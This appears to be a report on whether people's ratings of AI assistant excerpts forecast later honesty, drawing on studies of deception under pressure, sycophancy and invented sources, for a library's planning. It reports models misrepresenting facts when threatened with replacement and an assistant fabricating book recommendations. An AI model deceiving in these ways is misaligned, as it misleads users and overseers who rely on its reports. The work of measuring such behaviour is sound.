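|---|---|---|---|
| Use of "we" | 0.99 | 0.71 | 49% |
| Words expressing certainty | 0.93 | 0.60 | 21% |
| Planning, as a share of actions | 0.96 | 0.52 | 24% |
| Polite words | 0.91 | 0.48 | 13% |
| Looking up information, as a share of actions | 0.94 | 0.31 | 11% |

For the 79 features, reliability within a task ranged from 0.85 to 0.99. Consistency across tasks ranged from 0.30 to 0.73, with a median of about 0.49. These figures are inflated because the researchers had already discarded the features that failed.

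None of the features measures honesty or correctness. The action features also depend on an AI model's labels, which agreed only modestly with a person's labels in a check of 56 steps (kappa 0.30). The word counts don't depend on these labels, and they show the same drop between tasks.

The models differed in recognisable ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored almost two standard deviations above average for stating plans, and GPT-5.1 scored more than two and a half below. But the trait names can mislead. A model scores high on the trait Zhao and colleagues call "responsible" by using words such as "we", "you", "please" and "thanks". A rater who notices this wording in an excerpt can expect more of it elsewhere, but it doesn't show whether the assistant's claims are true.

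Planning was the only trait that correlated positively with task success (0.38). Newer models also planned more (0.42), so general progress in AI may explain much of that correlation.

### Pressure, longer tasks and earlier messages

In *DecepEval*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested nine current models directly for deception. They wrote 1,532 pairs of tasks in which the agent had the relevant facts, such as an error message about a missing file. One task in each pair was neutral, and the other gave the agent a reason or an opportunity to deceive, such as a threat to replace it if it missed a deadline. An AI judge, Claude Fable 5, decided whether the agent had misrepresented the facts. On a sample of 100 cases, its verdicts matched the combined verdicts of five people 97% of the time.

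The three types of task were reporting the results of software tools, writing code, and doing long jobs with progress reports and changing information. The table shows how similar the nine models' rankings by deception rate were on two sets of tasks. The correlations are calculated from the published rates.

| Sets of tasks compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Tool reports and coding, both neutral | 0.38 |
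| Tool reports and long jobs, both neutral | 0.53 |
| Coding and long jobs, both neutral | 0.75 |
| Neutral and pressured tool reports | 0.48 |
| Neutral and pressured coding | 0.63 |
| Neutral and pressured long jobs | −0.10 |

With only nine models, these correlations are rough. The 95% interval around 0.53, for example, runs from about −0.2 to 0.9. Some of the individual changes are too large to dismiss, though. Grok 4.5 deceived in 3% of cases on neutral long jobs, the second-lowest rate, but in 99.6% under pressure, the highest. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate in both versions, but its rate still rose from 1.5% to 48%.

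Correct ratings of short reports could also have misled people about longer work. Claude Opus 5 deceived in 9% of neutral tool reports and 58% of neutral long jobs, while Grok's rate fell from 6% to 3%. Long jobs contain more statements, and so more chances to deceive, but that can't explain why the two models' rates moved in opposite directions. The tasks deliberately put the models in difficult situations, so these rates don't estimate how often the models deceive people in everyday use.

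The difficulty of the questions may matter as well. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) reports that deception scores rose with the complexity of the problem in most of the older models it tested. People who see an assistant answer easy questions about opening hours may therefore learn little about how it handles a complicated complaint.

Earlier messages can also change an assistant's behaviour. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models four behavioural tests. Each model took the tests in the same conversation as a questionnaire about the behaviour, and again in a separate conversation. The researchers repeated this under 54 combinations of settings, system prompts (the operator's standing instructions) and questionnaire versions. They then correlated each model's behaviour in the two kinds of conversation.

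The average correlation was 0.98 for implicit bias, 0.45 for honesty, 0.41 for risk-taking in a card game and −0.02 for sycophancy. For sycophancy, the correlation was strongly negative in Qwen 235B (−0.96), Gemini 2.5 Flash (−0.90) and DeepSeek V3.1 (−0.89). The combinations that made these three models most deferential in one kind of session made them least deferential in the other. Kocielnik and colleagues explain that the questionnaire asked models to evaluate a policy, and the models tended to adopt that policy while it was still in the conversation.

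Only implicit bias was almost unchanged between sessions. The honesty test covered how models stated and revised their confidence, so the 0.45 figure may not apply to omissions or invented sources. An excerpt shows how sycophantic an assistant is towards a visitor after those particular messages, so the library should include conversations in which the visitor has already expressed a firm opinion and others in which they haven't.

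### How people generalise from one answer

People informally predict an assistant's behaviour whenever they see it do one thing well and trust it with another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and logic.

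Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change people's estimates, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were likely to. They also trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when people would change their minds. It predicted that people would revise their estimates 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

These habits can make a more capable model worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user may correctly use the first model only for arithmetic, but see the second solve a hard problem, trust it with all mathematics, and get more wrong answers from it than from the first.

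To test this on eight models, Vafa and colleagues used BERT's estimates of what people would believe after seeing one answer. When the model's next answer was right, the score was the estimated belief that it would be right. When it was wrong, the score was:

α × (1 − belief)

The researchers then rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. A larger α penalises misplaced trust more. When α was 1, which suits someone who would use a model they thought more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 scored highest (0.569). When α was 99, which suits someone who requires 99% confidence, it scored lowest (0.379).

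The second result is much weaker than it sounds, because all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392. At that setting, wrong answers determine nearly the whole score. So people would have given GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong, compared with 61% for Alpaca, a much weaker model. With 500 pairs of questions per model, a gap of about one percentage point could easily be random variation.

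All eight models are now obsolete, and people's expectations of AI have probably changed too, so a new test would need a new survey as well as new models. The reasoning still applies to the library's raters. Someone who reads Assistant C's clear and correct account of the harbour's tides may trust it to recommend a book on the subject, even though it invents things when it recommends books.

### How unreliable scores limit a forecast

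Even when behaviour does carry over, errors in the ratings and in the later measurements hide part of the relationship. Suppose each assistant's average rating is a true score plus a random error, and its measured behaviour on new tasks is its true behaviour plus another random error. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values, they make both sets of numbers more spread out but don't affect how the two vary together (their covariance):

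covariance of observed scores = covariance of true scores

A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Reliability is the true share of the observed variance, so each true standard deviation is the observed one multiplied by the square root of the reliability. Substituting this gives the attenuation formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of behaviour measure)

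Contreras found a reliability of 0.47 for models' average responsiveness ratings. If the ratings here have the same reliability, the behaviour measure has a reliability of 0.80, and the true correlation between the two is 0.60, then the observed correlation will be 0.60 × √(0.47 × 0.80), or about 0.37. The ratings would account for about 14% of the variance in measured behaviour. Even if the true correlation were perfect, the observed correlation would be only about 0.61.

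A weaker correlation also takes more assistants to detect. The library would need about 55 assistants for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.37. If better instructions and more transcripts raised the reliability of the ratings to 0.80, the expected correlation would be 0.48 and about 32 assistants would be enough. With the library's eight assistants, an observed correlation of 0.37 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.45 to 0.85.

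Researchers can also use the formula in reverse to help separate noisy measurement from inconsistent behaviour. They estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, planning had a reliability of 0.96 within a task and a correlation of 0.52 across tasks. If 0.96 applies to each task, the correction raises the correlation only to 0.54. Noise therefore explains very little of the inconsistency, and most of it would remain even with more runs of the same tasks.

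Correcting the figure doesn't make the library's actual ratings forecast any better, because those ratings still contain errors. The formula also fails if the errors are correlated. For example, if the same raters score both the excerpts and the later conversations, and all like Assistant C's style, their shared bias will make the forecast look more accurate than it is.

### A validation study

None of these studies used people's honesty ratings of excerpts to predict how honest an assistant would be on new tasks, so the library would have to run its own study. Contreras collected human ratings, but to test whether models' self-descriptions predicted them. Xu and colleagues measured deception in several situations but didn't use human ratings to predict it.

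The staff should first define the outcome, such as the share of conversations in which the assistant leaves the visitor with an important false belief that the assistant's own information contradicts. Raters then score excerpts from one set of conversations. Assistants that score badly must stay in the study, because the rest may be too similar to each other to test the forecast.

Next, the staff write down a forecast for each assistant before anyone sees the new conversations. They also choose a baseline to beat and decide how large an improvement would justify the cost of the ratings. Otherwise, they could easily try several ways of combining the scores afterwards and report the one that happened to work.

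The new conversations should differ from the old ones in planned ways. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) propose three tests of increasing difficulty for AI agents. The first uses a random set of held-out tasks, the second leaves out a whole type of task, and the third rewords tasks, changes names or adds irrelevant details. They consider the first so easy that "passes are uninformative, failures are damning". The library could test the assistant on new questions about fees, then on local history, with that whole subject left out of the original sample, and finally on reworded questions. It should also include long conversations and insistent visitors, since deception rates changed so much with both.

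People who haven't seen the ratings should check the new replies against the fact sheets and logs. Suppose raters without fact sheets have read 100 excerpts from each assistant, and librarians have checked the same excerpts against the facts. The staff then hold 200 new conversations with each assistant. (All these figures are invented.)

| Assistant | Forecast from raters: excerpts flagged | Forecast from fact-checking: excerpts found misleading | Result: new conversations that misled |
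|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| B | 6% | 7% | 5% |
| C | 5% | 15% | 18% |
| D | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| E | 12% | 10% | 15% |
| F | 8% | 6% | 7% |
| G | 9% | 12% | 14% |
| H | 16% | 17% | 15% |

The raters' forecasts miss by an average of 3.75 percentage points. A baseline that predicts 10% for every assistant misses by 5, so the ratings contain some useful information. But forecasts based on fact-checking miss by 2.25 points. If the librarians have to check the excerpts anyway, the unaided ratings add work without improving the forecast.

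Most of the difference comes from Assistant C and its invented sources. Without C, the raters miss by an average of 2.4 points and the fact-checkers by 2.1. The library could conclude that unaided raters are unsafe to rely on for assistants that cite sources, but it would need to test more assistants to show that fact-checkers predict better in general. The results are also uncertain, since a rate of 12% in 200 conversations has a margin of error of about 4.5 points.

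When a competition has a public ranking and a later hidden test, the public ranking serves as a forecast fixed in advance. Patel and colleagues describe one such competition for AI agents that help maintain industrial equipment. The public and hidden rankings correlated at 0.69 among 20 teams in the planning track, but at −0.13 among 13 teams in the execution track (95% interval −0.64 to 0.45). Average scores in the planning track still fell by 11.3 points on the hidden test, so a forecast can get much of the ranking right and still overestimate how well the systems will score.

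### When a forecast expires

A forecast applies to a particular version of the model with particular instructions and tools, and a developer can replace that version without changing the product's name. Zhao and colleagues scored the June and October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The score for "responsible" wording fell from 4.33 standard deviations above the average model to 1.67 above, and the score for planning fell from 0.97 above to 0.96 below. The two versions may have done different tasks, and the statistical adjustment can only partly correct for this. Even so, the changes are large enough that ratings of one version shouldn't be applied to the other.

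The library can cause a similar change itself. If it adds "Always give visitors a definite answer" to Assistant E's system prompt, E may stop admitting that it doesn't know whether the library lends e-readers. E's earlier high honesty scores would then no longer predict how honestly it answers.

Asking an assistant how it will behave cannot replace testing it again. Kocielnik and colleagues also gave models system prompts describing a character. With these prompts, the models' self-descriptions became more consistent between sessions in 75% of model-task combinations, but they generally predicted behaviour no better than without them.

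The library should record the model version, system prompt, tools and test date with every set of ratings. It should also keep a fixed set of test questions private and rerun them after each change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of misleading replies from 5% to 15%, the library needs about 140 independent conversations before the change and 140 after. Some updates arrive without notice, so the staff should also repeat the test on a schedule.
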